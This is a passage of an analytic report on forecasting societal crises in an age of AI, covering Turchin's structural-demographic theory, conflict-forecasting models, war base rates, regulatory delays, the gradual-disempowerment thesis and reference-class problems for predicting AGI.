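albrt (2024), in *A Simple Desultory Analytic*, objects that Turchin presents *End Times*, a book for general readers, as the result of quantitative research on 10,000 years of history but does not include that research. This is a fair criticism of the book, though Turchin had published the American model in 2013 and posted its data and code in 2020. A reviewer quoted in Book Marks' collection of press reviews of *End Times* doubts that even the most sophisticated theory of this kind is much use for short-term predictions.

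A bigger problem is the choice of cases, nearly all of which are crises. Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty that researchers have studied in detail, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt, and report that the theory's predictions hold up well. Suppose researchers found high pressure before 18 of 20 crises. This would be strong evidence for the theory if pressure had been high in only 2 of 20 calm periods, but no evidence if it had been high in 18 of them. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, a forecaster also needs to know how often high pressure was a false alarm.

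Turchin and Korotayev reply mainly that the later studies used new data. They admit that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because the same cases had helped to build the theory, but point out that geologists and astronomers also test theories on past events that the theorists did not know about. They also use Russia's Time of Troubles, in the early seventeenth century, to distinguish the theory from the simpler one that poverty alone causes unrest. If the simpler theory were right, the Troubles should have started when living standards fell and ended when they recovered. They say this did not happen, and that unrest continues until elite numbers fall too.

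In a passage that a reader quoted to Turchin online, Goldstone conceded that the original book understated the role of ideology in causing revolutions. People also need a story in which the rulers are evil and change is possible, and PSI has no term for this.

#### Missing data in Seshat

Since 2011 Turchin and more than a hundred other researchers have been turning historians' knowledge of past societies into a database called Seshat. A research assistant might record whether a society had written laws or professional soldiers. Many historians distrust this method, because a yes-or-no entry can hide a long scholarly debate or a complete lack of evidence.

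The best-known dispute concerned religion. In 2019 a team that included Turchin used Seshat to argue, in *Nature*, that belief in gods who punish immoral behavior appeared only after societies had become large and complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues found that the analysis had treated missing information about such beliefs as evidence that people did not hold them, and that the main result depended on this choice. Information was often missing for small early societies because they left no writing. The team retracted the paper in 2021, revised the data, and published a new analysis that reached much the same conclusion.

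The same mistake could easily affect research on revolutions, though the dispute was not about them. A society with few surviving records will seem to have had few uprisings. Turchin has looked for evidence that does not depend on written records, and in April 2026 he described hoards of buried coins as a numerical measure of instability. People bury their savings in dangerous times, and those who die or flee never dig them up. But the number of hoards found also depends on how many coins were in circulation and where people have dug since.

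### One way into a crisis and many ways out

In more recent work, Turchin limits what the theory can predict. He compares a society approaching a crisis to a heavy ball rolling down a narrow valley, which is very hard to stop or turn. At the point of crisis the valley opens out. Some paths from there lead to collapse and others avoid civil war, and a fairly small push from a party or a movement can affect which path the society takes.

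A larger study supports the second part of this account. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (2025), Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, including Turchin, coded the consequences of 168 crises from prehistory to the post-industrial age. The consequences varied widely and were uncorrelated with one another, so a crisis that brought an epidemic, for example, was no more likely than others to bring constitutional reform. They conclude that the consequences are largely unpredictable and that there is no typical crisis.

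SUERF's *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, a policy brief by members of the same group, reports that the vast majority of the crises they examined ended in massive loss of life, civil war, the failure of critical institutions or complete collapse. Only a few societies got through with mild consequences. This probably overstates the base rate of severe outcomes, because mild crises leave fewer traces and historians are less likely to call them crises. Most of the cases also come from societies without elections, pensions or modern police, so it would be a mistake to apply the rate directly to the United States in 2026.

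Turchin's claim that societies under high pressure follow a narrow path into crisis has to be tested against societies that were under such pressure but never had a crisis, and these are the scarcest cases. Hoyer (2025) describes a few in which unrest never fully materialized. If there were many more, high pressure would lead to crisis less reliably than Turchin thinks.

If the theory is roughly right, a country with a high and rising PSI faces a greater risk of serious unrest over the next decade or two. The theory can't predict the year, the trigger or the winner, and it gives little guidance on whether the unrest will end in reform or war. It is also vague about how long the unrest will last. Turchin and Korotayev give a median of 10 to 15 years for periods of enhanced instability, while Turchin in 2025 wrote of disintegration lasting many decades, as in France from 1562 to 1661. Either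 peace or continued unrest in the 2030s would therefore fit one of these estimates.

Another model uses some of the same factors but gives a different forecast. *Using AI to model future societal instability* (Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, 2025) leaves out elites and concentrates on aging. As the share of people of working age falls, governments have to pay for more pensions and health care from a smaller tax base. Zeng, Blank and Schroeder expect a spending crisis in China, where the working-age share is set to fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050. In the United States, Sweden and India, they expect social tensions rather than political breakdown. Both models include strained public finances, so a forecaster could not use rising debt alone to choose between them.

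### When AI replaces professionals

Turchin applies the theory to AI in an essay titled *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*. Between 1900 and 1960, the number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million as engines replaced them. This caused no unrest, since horses have no social power. Men without college degrees have some, and many voted for populists as their wages stagnated. But Turchin thinks revolutions need organizers, who usually come from the educated classes, and AI threatens the jobs of those classes.

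Turchin worries most that a surplus of lawyers could lead to unrest. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained as lawyers. The number of lawyers per 1,000 people in the United States rose from 1.5 in 1970 to 4 in 2010. About a quarter of new law graduates earned around $190,000, while about half earned around $60,000, often with $160,000 or more of student debt. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44% of legal work. Turchin expects generative AI to cause a huge shock to society within about a decade, and writes that societies with a similar surplus of ambitious young people usually had a revolution, a civil war or both.

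The list of revolutionary lawyers is weak evidence, because lawyers are common among political leaders of every kind. The essay also mentions Lincoln and Gandhi. The timing also fits the theory poorly, since the number of lawyers per person more than doubled between 1970 and 2010, while riots in the United States declined. The theory allows for long delays, but if a surplus can take four decades to have an effect, a forecast of trouble within one decade needs other support.

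The economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman also worry about professionals, but they start from how the rich earn their money. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026) describes a class that is rich from both work and property. Its members are in the top tenth of the population by labor income, capital income and total income. About 30% of the top tenth of American earners qualify, or 3% of the population, and the share has grown since the early 1980s. In Mexico it is below 1%, because people with large fortunes rarely work for a salary and well-paid doctors rarely own much.

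The essay's Italian edition, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026), opens with the claim that this forty-year arrangement, in which the same people held the best jobs and received much of the financial income, is ending. If AI cuts professional salaries, people who already own shares may be all right, but a young lawyer who planned to save from a high salary and buy shares would lose the usual way of becoming an owner.

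### What the published equations leave out

The calculations below suggest that the published PSI equations would miss this problem, even though PSI at first seems well suited to studying it. The calculations are this report's own and do not come from Turchin or Milanović.

The first case is a fall in ordinary wages. Suppose workers receive half of GDP and elites make up 10% of the population. The average elite income is 0.5/0.1, or 5 times GDP per person. If wages fall by 10% and GDP stays the same, workers receive 45% and elites divide 55%, so the average elite income rises to 5.5 times GDP per person. EMP falls by 9% because richer elites have less to fight over, while MMP rises by 11% because workers are poorer. The two changes almost cancel, so PSI rises by only 1%. If workers had started with 60% of GDP, the same wage cut would at first have lowered PSI by about 3%.

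The trouble comes later, as the larger surplus draws more people into the elite. Substituting the formula for ε into EMP gives

EMP = e² / (s(1 − λw))

EMP depends on the square of the number of elites, because a larger elite means both smaller incomes for its members and more rivals for each government job. In the example, EMP returns to its original level once elites make up about 10.5% of the population. At 12%, EMP is 31% and PSI 45% above their starting levels. In the equations, a fall in wages first raises elite incomes and later leaves more elites competing for government jobs.

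Suppose AI leaves ordinary wages alone but takes over much of the work of lawyers and other professionals, and their lost income goes to the owners of AI companies. Both groups are elites in the model, so the surplus, the number of elites and their average income stay the same, and PSI doesn't change. If the displaced professionals no longer count as elites and the elite shrinks from 10% to 8% of the population, EMP falls by 36%, and the model would show less stress after the event that Turchin fears.

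A version that could represent it would need to separate owners from credentialed aspirants, meaning people whose claim to an elite position depends on their education and salary. Let a be the aspirants' share of the population and φ the proportion of the surplus that goes to owners. Then

average income of aspirants = (1 − φ)(1 − λw)/a

Suppose owners are 1% of the population and aspirants 9%, and each group starts with half of a surplus worth 50% of GDP. The aspirants' average income is then 2.8 times GDP per person. If AI raises the owners' share of the surplus to 70%, the aspirants' average income falls to 1.7 times GDP per person. EMP calculated for the aspirants alone rises by 67%, although the average income of the whole elite is still 5 times GDP per person.

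The split brings new unknowns. Nobody has estimated how φ responds to AI, or whether 9% of the population with falling incomes can cause more unrest than a much richer 1% can prevent. The two groups also overlap, as Milanović and Gilman's figures show. A professional who earns $200,000 in salary and $100,000 from investments could lose 40% of the salary and break even if the investments paid 80% more. Someone who has just left law school in debt has no investment income to offset a loss, so the split may be between older and younger professionals.

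Elite numbers would also need a different equation. In the published equation, people keep moving into the elite as long as ordinary wages are low, even if law graduates can't find work. In reality, students would probably notice, and some would choose other careers. If they did, AI could worsen elite overproduction for a decade and then reduce it.

### What the 2026 data show about graduates

So far, the evidence that AI has displaced educated workers is mixed. *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines, 2026) reports that young Americans with new degrees have a higher unemployment rate than workers as a whole, but that economists disagree about whether AI is the reason. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) reports that American payroll data show tentative signs of slower hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, while studies from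 Denmark and Australia find little evidence that AI is to blame.

The most recent of these studies is Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), which uses US survey data up to August 2026. It covers people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and have left education. Their unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with previous summers. They found no spike in unemployment and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not actively looking. They did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely.

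This counts against the view that a large wave of displaced graduates already exists. It is less informative about Turchin's argument, which concerns people with advanced degrees, because the study leaves out anyone who went on to law school. Unemployment is also an incomplete measure of elite frustration, because a law graduate working as an office assistant is employed but is still the kind of disappointed aspirant the theory describes.

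AI may also change the value of a qualification without eliminating jobs. Leigh describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by about 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. In a separate experiment, access to AI closed about three quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. Narrower gaps might reduce popular anger and lower mass mobilization potential (MMP), but they would also make a degree less useful for getting ahead, which might frustrate people who had paid for one.

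The owners' side of the split is easier to see. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects AI to slow wage growth rather than cause mass unemployment, as investment moves into data centers that employ few people. Krugman warns against a model with only two classes, because neither workers nor owners are all alike. He also notes that workers' share of national income was falling rapidly even before the AI boom. That share includes the salaries of executives and lawyers, so it differs from the workers' share in the PSI equations. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, argues that AI has so far rewarded people who were already doing well, which is nearly the opposite of an attack on the elite.

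The youth bulge is one component of PSI, and its decline is now lowering the index. When a reader suggested that the United States had too few young people for a revolution, Turchin agreed that the bulge had peaked in the late 2010s and that the most volatile age group was shrinking, but he did not consider this the most important driver.

#### What would count against the AI extension

In his essay, Turchin claims that AI will displace many highly educated people and that their displacement will cause serious unrest. If lawyers and other professionals still have good careers in the mid-2030s, the first claim will have been wrong and the second will remain untested.

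Suppose AI took over much of the work of professionals, and their incomes and job prospects fell much further in some countries than in others. The second claim would be doubtful if political violence then rose no more in the badly affected countries than elsewhere. The test has to compare countries because unrest in the United States was already rising before generative AI existed, so a further rise there could have too many other explanations. The link through counter-elites would also be doubtful if displaced professionals were no more common among the leaders of violent movements than professionals of the same age who had kept their jobs.

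Researchers would have to choose the measures in advance this time. Riots and deaths from political violence would be better measures than demonstrations, and the choice of countries should not depend on where unrest has already broken out. Researchers could also publish 2026 values for a version of PSI that separates owners from aspirants, before anyone knows how many lawyers AI will replace.

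## State capacity, state failure and war

Political scientists who forecast civil wars and coups have compared unstable countries with calm ones for decades, and their record shows how accurate such forecasts can be.

### Forecasting from country-years

The usual unit of data is the country-year, such as Mali in 1988. Researchers record what each country was like in each year and whether serious instability began soon afterwards. They then look for features that were more common before instability began.

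Jack Goldstone, whose theory of revolutions Turchin extended, also worked on one of the best-known models of this kind. He built it with Bates and other colleagues for the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, and they published it in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. They listed 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, genocides and the collapse of democracies.

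Instability began in only 1.9% of about 7,500 country-years, so they used a method from medical research on rare diseases. They matched each of 117 outbreaks of instability with three stable countries from the same region, and compared conditions two years before the outbreak. For an African country that became unstable in 1969, for example, they compared its 1967 data with 1967 data from three stable African countries.

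The final model uses only four inputs: regime type, infant mortality, whether at least four neighboring countries have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. Regime type matters most. The odds of instability were highest in partial democracies split into hostile factions, at about 37 times those in full autocracies, other things being equal.

Many other variables didn't improve the forecasts, including inequality, inflation and public debt. High debt is therefore not much of a warning sign by itself. Debt is one of the inputs to Turchin's Political Stress Indicator, but this result doesn't refute structural-demographic theory, since a model that forecasts two years ahead could miss pressures that build over decades.

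To test the model, Goldstone and colleagues estimated it on data up to 1994 and ranked the world's countries by their risk for 1995. They repeated this for each year up to 2004, each time using only data from earlier years. Of the 21 outbreaks in those ten years, 18 occurred in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth.

This was only partly an out-of-sample test, because the model's four inputs had been chosen using data that ran to 2003. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) later found that the model was most accurate in 1995–2004, the years of the test, and relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If AI changes these causes, it will add to changes that were already happening without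 it.

### Why most of the warnings were false alarms

The table shows how the model did from 1995 to 2004, counting a place in the riskiest fifth as a warning.

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 |

The model was right in 1,010 of 1,246 country-years, or 81%, and it caught 86% of the outbreaks. Yet only 18 of its 251 warnings came true, or 7%. The reason is that outbreaks are so rare. If b is the base rate, h the share of outbreaks that the model catches, and f the share of stable country-years that get a warning anyway, then

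share of warnings that come true = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

Here b is 1.7%, h is 86% and f is 19%. If b and h stayed the same, f would have to fall to about 1.5% for half of the warnings to come true.

The warnings were still informative. Instability followed 7% of them, compared with 0.3% of country-years without a warning. Counting by year also makes the model look worse than it was. If a country gets a warning every year from 1996 to 1999 and collapses in 1999, the first three count as false alarms. In the riskiest tenth, the chance of an outbreak was about 11% per year, or about 45% over five years. A government can therefore use the model to decide which countries to watch, but not to predict which of them will collapse next year.

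### Monthly forecasts of violence

ViEWS, a system from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), makes more detailed forecasts. *ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that gave the chance of political violence in each of the next 36 months for every country in Africa and every square of about 55 by 55 kilometers. The country forecasts combined 16 models, with inputs such as past violence, protests, coups, elections, droughts, poverty and political institutions. Models that had done well on earlier data got more weight.

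ViEWS had a Brier score of 0.075 for conflicts involving a government when tested on data from 2016 to 2018 that it had not seen, down from 0.097 for the previous version. Hegre and colleagues also checked the forecasts that ViEWS published every month from July 2018 to December 2019. These were about as accurate as the earlier tests on past data had suggested, which is better evidence than there is for any theory of revolutions.

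Some of this accuracy comes from the fact that wars tend to continue. ViEWS expected Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to remain the most violent countries in Africa, which a forecaster might have predicted without a model. The natural benchmark is therefore a forecast of no change, and ViEWS has a mixed record against it. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) finds that ViEWS does much better on most measures, but that the no-change forecast is competitive on the Brier score. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) compares forecasts of changes in the number of deaths. It finds that ViEWS beats the no-change forecast on squared error but loses to it on a score that adds a penalty for getting the direction wrong.

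Other models have also performed poorly. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most entries in an earlier competition did worse than a no-change forecast on common measures. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. The no-change forecast is hard to beat because 87% of country-months have no deaths in armed conflict. For the next competition, the organizers asked for ranges of possible death tolls. According to PRIO, the leader in February 2025 was the organizers' own simple benchmark, which uses a country's recent death tolls as the range for its future ones.

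*The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that uses only the history of violence and nearly matches the best version of ViEWS. Given a random case of conflict and a random case of peace, it assigns the conflict the higher risk 93% of the time. Its average precision is only 0.27, which means that roughly a quarter of its warnings come true, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Most warnings are false alarms despite the good ranking, again because conflict is rare.

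Conflict forecasting systems also have a short horizon. In ViEWS, recent violence is most useful for predicting the next few months, while slow-moving factors such as poverty matter more three years ahead. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) suggests that how a conflict will develop probably can't be forecast reliably even 12 months out. Forecasting whether AI will cause unrest in the 2030s means looking much further ahead. Any violence AI caused in countries that are now peaceful would also be the kind of outbreak these systems are worst at predicting.

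### Do states weaken with age?

Another way to look further ahead is to ask how long states last. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied the statistics of human lifespans to premodern states. They found that a state's yearly risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding, then leveled off. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the data cover 324 states over five millennia, and the pattern was similar in Europe, China and the early Americas. Possible causes include environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense.

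An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman, using about 40 empires, found no effect of age on the risk of collapse. If that risk is a constant 0.5% a year, for example, a 200-year-old state has the same 61% chance of surviving another century as a new one.

The larger dataset is better evidence, but the records could exaggerate the rise. A kingdom that lasted five years is less likely to appear in them than one that lasted two hundred, which would make young states look safer than they were. The leveling off could also have another explanation, since fragile states tend to end early and the old ones that remain may have been sturdier from the start.

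According to CSER, a Cambridge research center on existential risk, the dataset also counts conquests, transformations and changes of dynasty as endings, along with collapses. When one Chinese dynasty replaced another, the dataset records the end of a state, but most people's lives may have gone on much as before. The results are therefore not a base rate for the breakdown of a society.

Scheffer thinks the mechanisms that destabilized old states still operate, and perceived unfairness does still cause anger. But modern states differ in ways that should affect how their risk of ending changes with age. Conquest has been rare since 1945, and elections can replace a government without ending the state. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long African political systems last, finds that in some countries the risk of change is high at first, then falls, and later rises again, while other countries show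 different patterns.

It isn't even clear how to apply the premodern curve to the United States. Counting from 1789, when the constitution took effect, the country is 237 years old and its risk should have stopped rising. Counting from the end of the Civil War, it is 161 and its risk should still be rising, but neither result gives any information about AI.

### Rising powers and war

States can also break down because they lose wars, and many people worry that competition over AI could contribute to a war between the United States and China. The most famous base rate for such a war comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, whose *Destined for War* (2017) lists 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of those cases ended in war.

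If the cases were independent, 12 wars in 16 cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. They are not fully independent, because the Second World War counts as two of the twelve wars, one for Germany's challenge in Europe and one for Japan's in the Pacific.

Critics have also objected to how Allison chose and described the cases. Joseph Nye argued that Germany had already passed Britain in industrial strength by 1900, and that Germany's fear of a rising Russia helped cause the First World War. On his account, a rising power still contributed to the war, but that power was Russia rather than Germany. The list also leaves out some peaceful transitions, such as China overtaking Japan as Asia's largest economy around 2010. Adding four such cases would reduce the share of cases that ended in war to 12 in 20, or 60%.

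Even if the 75% rate were right, it would apply to whole rivalries, which often lasted generations. If a typical rivalry lasted 50 years, a 75% chance of war over the whole period equals about 24% per decade. The two cases on Allison's list that fall entirely after 1945, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany, both ended without a war. Nuclear weapons are an obvious possible reason in the case of the Cold War.

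#### Has war declined?

Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the long peace between great powers reflects a real change, caused partly by trade, democracy and a growing distaste for war. If so, Allison's older cases should count for less. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb replied that a few extreme wars account for most war deaths, so a few decades without one are weak evidence of such a change.

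Aaron Clauset used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to test whether luck could explain the relative peace since 1945. Among the larger wars, the chance that a war kills more than x soldiers is roughly proportional to x^(−0.53). Clauset found that the period since 1945 was not unusual enough to rule out luck, and that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to do so.

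A rough calculation shows why it takes so long. There were two world wars in the 123 years from 1823 to 1945. If such wars keep occurring at random at that rate, the chance of having none in the 81 years since is

e^(−81 × 2/123) ≈ 27%

The chance would not fall below 5% until about 2130.

Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), separated how often states start conflicts from how deadly the conflicts become. States started fewer conflicts after the Cold War ended, but Braumoeller found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård, however, allowed for a change in how deadly wars were, without fixing its date in advance, and found evidence that wars became less deadly after about 1965.

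The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Pinker never claimed that another enormous war was impossible, and failing to rule out luck does not show that nothing has changed. There have been so few very large wars that the data fit a lasting decline and a lucky run about equally well.

#### What this supports about the United States and China

No two nuclear-armed great powers have fought a full-scale war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If the yearly risk had been above 3.8%, a peace that long would have had less than a 5% chance. That yearly risk compounds to 32% per decade, so the record is compatible with a risk per decade anywhere from almost zero to about a third, a range that includes Allison's 24%.

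That range is wide, but it still limits which forecasts history alone can support. Someone who puts the chance of war between the United States and China in the next decade at 70% has to explain why this rivalry is so much more dangerous than the Cold War.

AI might help cause a war. If one government believed that its rival was about to gain a permanent military lead through AI, it might attack or sabotage the rival's data centers first. AI could also weaken deterrence by making it easier to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles. History offers only a few loose parallels. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not go to war to keep it, but one case can't show how China or the United States would behave in a similar position. The war statistics are a reasonable starting point for estimating the risk of war in general, but they don't show how much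 to adjust that estimate for AI.

### How governments learned to tax and regulate

Governments can also influence what AI does if they have enough state capacity, which is the ability to raise revenue, enforce rules and carry out decisions. They built this capacity slowly, often to pay for wars. Britain introduced an income tax in 1799 to fight France, abolished it in 1816 after winning, and brought it back in 1842. In the United States, the number of people paying federal income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945. From 1943, employers deducted the tax from wages, so the government could collect from millions of people without visiting them.

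Enforcing rules took time too. Britain passed laws in 1802 and 1819 to protect factory children, but factory owners could largely ignore them. Parliament did not provide paid inspectors until 1833, and then it provided only four for the whole country.

#### How long does a regulator take?

A small reference class can give a rough idea of how long governments take to regulate a dangerous new technology. The cases below are forms of transport and energy in the United States whose accidents could kill many people. The delay is measured from the start of regular commercial use until a federal body gets real power to enforce safety rules.

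| Technology | Commercial use | Federal safety regulator | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1807 | 1852 | 45 years |
| Railways | 1830 | 1893 | 63 years |
| Cars | 1896 | 1966 | 70 years |
| Airlines | 1914 | 1926 | 12 years |
| Nuclear power | 1957 | 1954 | −3 years |

The median delay is 45 years, but the range is so wide that the median is a poor forecast for any one technology. The dates are also debatable. Congress had passed a weaker steamboat law in 1838, and it replaced the nuclear regulator in the 1970s because the same agency was promoting nuclear power. Adding medicines or pipelines would change the median.

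The reasons for the delays are more informative than the average delay. Steamboat boilers exploded for decades before Congress created an effective inspection service. Airlines got a regulator quickly, in part because the industry wanted one to persuade nervous passengers that flying was safe. Nuclear power had one from the start because the government had developed the technology and controlled the fuel.

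AI regulation has been fast by these standards, at least in Europe. Since August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans since January 2026, but Congress has not created a federal regulator for AI. All but one of the delays in the table lasted longer than the four years that have passed so far.

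Calendar time may be the wrong comparison, though. Cars in 1906 were not much more capable than cars in 1904. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold in the two years it might take a regulator to write and adopt a detailed rule. The European regulatory powers are also only a few months old, and Britain's early factory laws show that a law can exist for decades before anyone enforces it. A functioning AI regulator would need staff who can find out what a model can do.

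### Did states serve people because they needed them?

Even a capable state may not use its power to benefit its citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states have done so largely because they depended on their citizens. Governments needed people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. To get a productive workforce and a willing army, they had to offer schools, legal rights and eventually votes. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced much of the growth of European states to rulers' need to pay for war.

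In this account, people influence the state deliberately, for example by voting, and also simply by being necessary to it. The second kind of influence exists even under a dictator, who needs police officers willing to make arrests. If AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers, it removes this second kind and may weaken the first. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling, because each government might automate in response to rival states doing so, and each company in response to its competitors.

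Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people permanently unable to influence the institutions that govern them, and possibly with human extinction. This claim is much larger than the one about the history of states. It depends on AI becoming better than people at almost everything, and on nobody managing to stop the process.

The historical claim has some support, but rulers who needed people's work have often forced them to do it. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, labor became scarce and valuable. Serfdom declined in much of western Europe, where peasants could leave for better terms, but landlords in much of eastern Europe tightened it over the following centuries. Workers seem to gain influence when a state needs them and they can also refuse.

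The evidence on schools is mixed as well. Kulveit and colleagues cite Agustina Paglayan's work to show that states expanded education because they depended on their citizens, but Paglayan found that states often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience. Kulveit and colleagues also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. China's government also invested heavily in education, but the country has not become a democracy.

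Retired people are another difficulty for the theory. They do little paid work and don't serve in armies, but rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. Their votes seem to protect them well even though they have no economic bargaining power. A defender could reply that today's workers support pensions because they expect to need them, and that retired people vote in a system that still depends on workers. No society has yet tested whether voting rights survive when hardly anyone's work is needed.

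### What oil states show

States funded mainly by oil come closest to such a test. Political scientists call them rentier states because most of their income is rent from a natural resource. If governments serve people in exchange for taxes, oil money should make governments less responsive.

Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries which depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and several other differences. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that comparing countries at the same time can mislead, since oil-rich countries might have been autocratic anyway. They followed each country over a long period, in some cases from before it produced oil, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries more autocratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took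 over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profits.

The political effect of oil wealth seems to depend on how a country was governed before it. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar give citizens generous benefits but much less political power. In Equatorial Guinea, average income rose sharply after oil companies found large fields in the 1990s, but most people stayed poor. Money that doesn't come from taxpayers seems to help unaccountable rulers stay unaccountable, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies.

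This is somewhat reassuring about AI, since many of the countries likely to profit most from it are democracies. But oil removes only some of a state's dependence on people. In 1978 Iran's government had huge oil revenues and a large army. Then oil workers went on strike, and in February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, which ended the regime. A government with automated oil fields and automated security forces would not have had either problem.

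### How AI could remove the old condition

AI could reduce the state's dependence on taxes from wages without making anyone poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to profits. A government that taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15% collects 18 + 6 = 24, and 75% of this comes from wages. Now suppose AI doubles output, wages stay at 60 and profits rise to 140. The government collects 18 + 21 = 39, but only 46% of it comes from wages. Workers are as well off as before and the government has more money to spend on them, but it would lose a smaller share of its revenue if they stopped working.

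Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people may have good public services and less crime while losing influence over what the state does. The state's dependence on human police and soldiers matters at least as much here as its dependence on taxes, because automated forces would not refuse orders. AI surveillance could also help a government stop protests before they grow.

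This process might not run smoothly to the end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. If AI damaged the economy or the state badly enough, it could interrupt its own development, because data centers need reliable electricity, chips and investors. Voters could also see the change coming and pass laws while they still had influence, for example by requiring that human officers command police and military units. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to use their wealth to oppose such laws.

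Democracies have usually survived new technologies, but those technologies left governments dependent on workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues predict trouble only when that dependence ends. The record therefore fits both their theory and the more hopeful view that elections and laws are enough by themselves, so a forecaster can't use it to decide between them.

Tax data could show whether governments' dependence on their citizens' work is ending. In 2024, income and payroll taxes supplied more than 80% of US federal revenue, and most of that came from wages. If the share of revenue from wages fell much further in some democracies than in others, researchers could check whether those governments became less responsive to ordinary voters. If they stayed as responsive as before, even after machines had taken over much of the work of police and soldiers, that would be strong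 evidence against the theory.

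## AI questions with no agreed reference class

Machines have never replaced the workers and soldiers a government depended on, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a base rate. The same is true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and of the loss of human control that might follow. Forecasters have still tried to find base rates for these events by placing them in broader classes that have past cases.

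### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, and the classes often have different rates. In *The Logic of Chance*, the English logician John Venn supposes that nine out of ten English people become less healthy when they move to Madeira, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis become healthier there. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Neither rate shows whether he should go. If English people with tuberculosis make up a small part of both groups, both rates could hold whether all of them became healthier in Madeira or none did.

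The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which for Smith would be other English people with tuberculosis. Car insurers do roughly this when they group drivers by city, age and type of car. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate might vary by about 20% depending on the data it uses, which is good enough for selling insurance.

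Political events are harder to classify. When Greece seemed likely to leave the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever done so. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't settle which class to use for AGI, because AGI has no past cases and people disagree about how to widen the class.

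### How long have people been trying to build AGI?

One way to widen the class is to treat each year of AI research as an attempt to build AGI. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. He imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how likely it is to rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any trials, all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely.

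After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then 1/(n + 2). The chance of failing m more times in a row is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

because everything in between cancels. Therefore

chance of a first success within m years = m/(n + m + 1)

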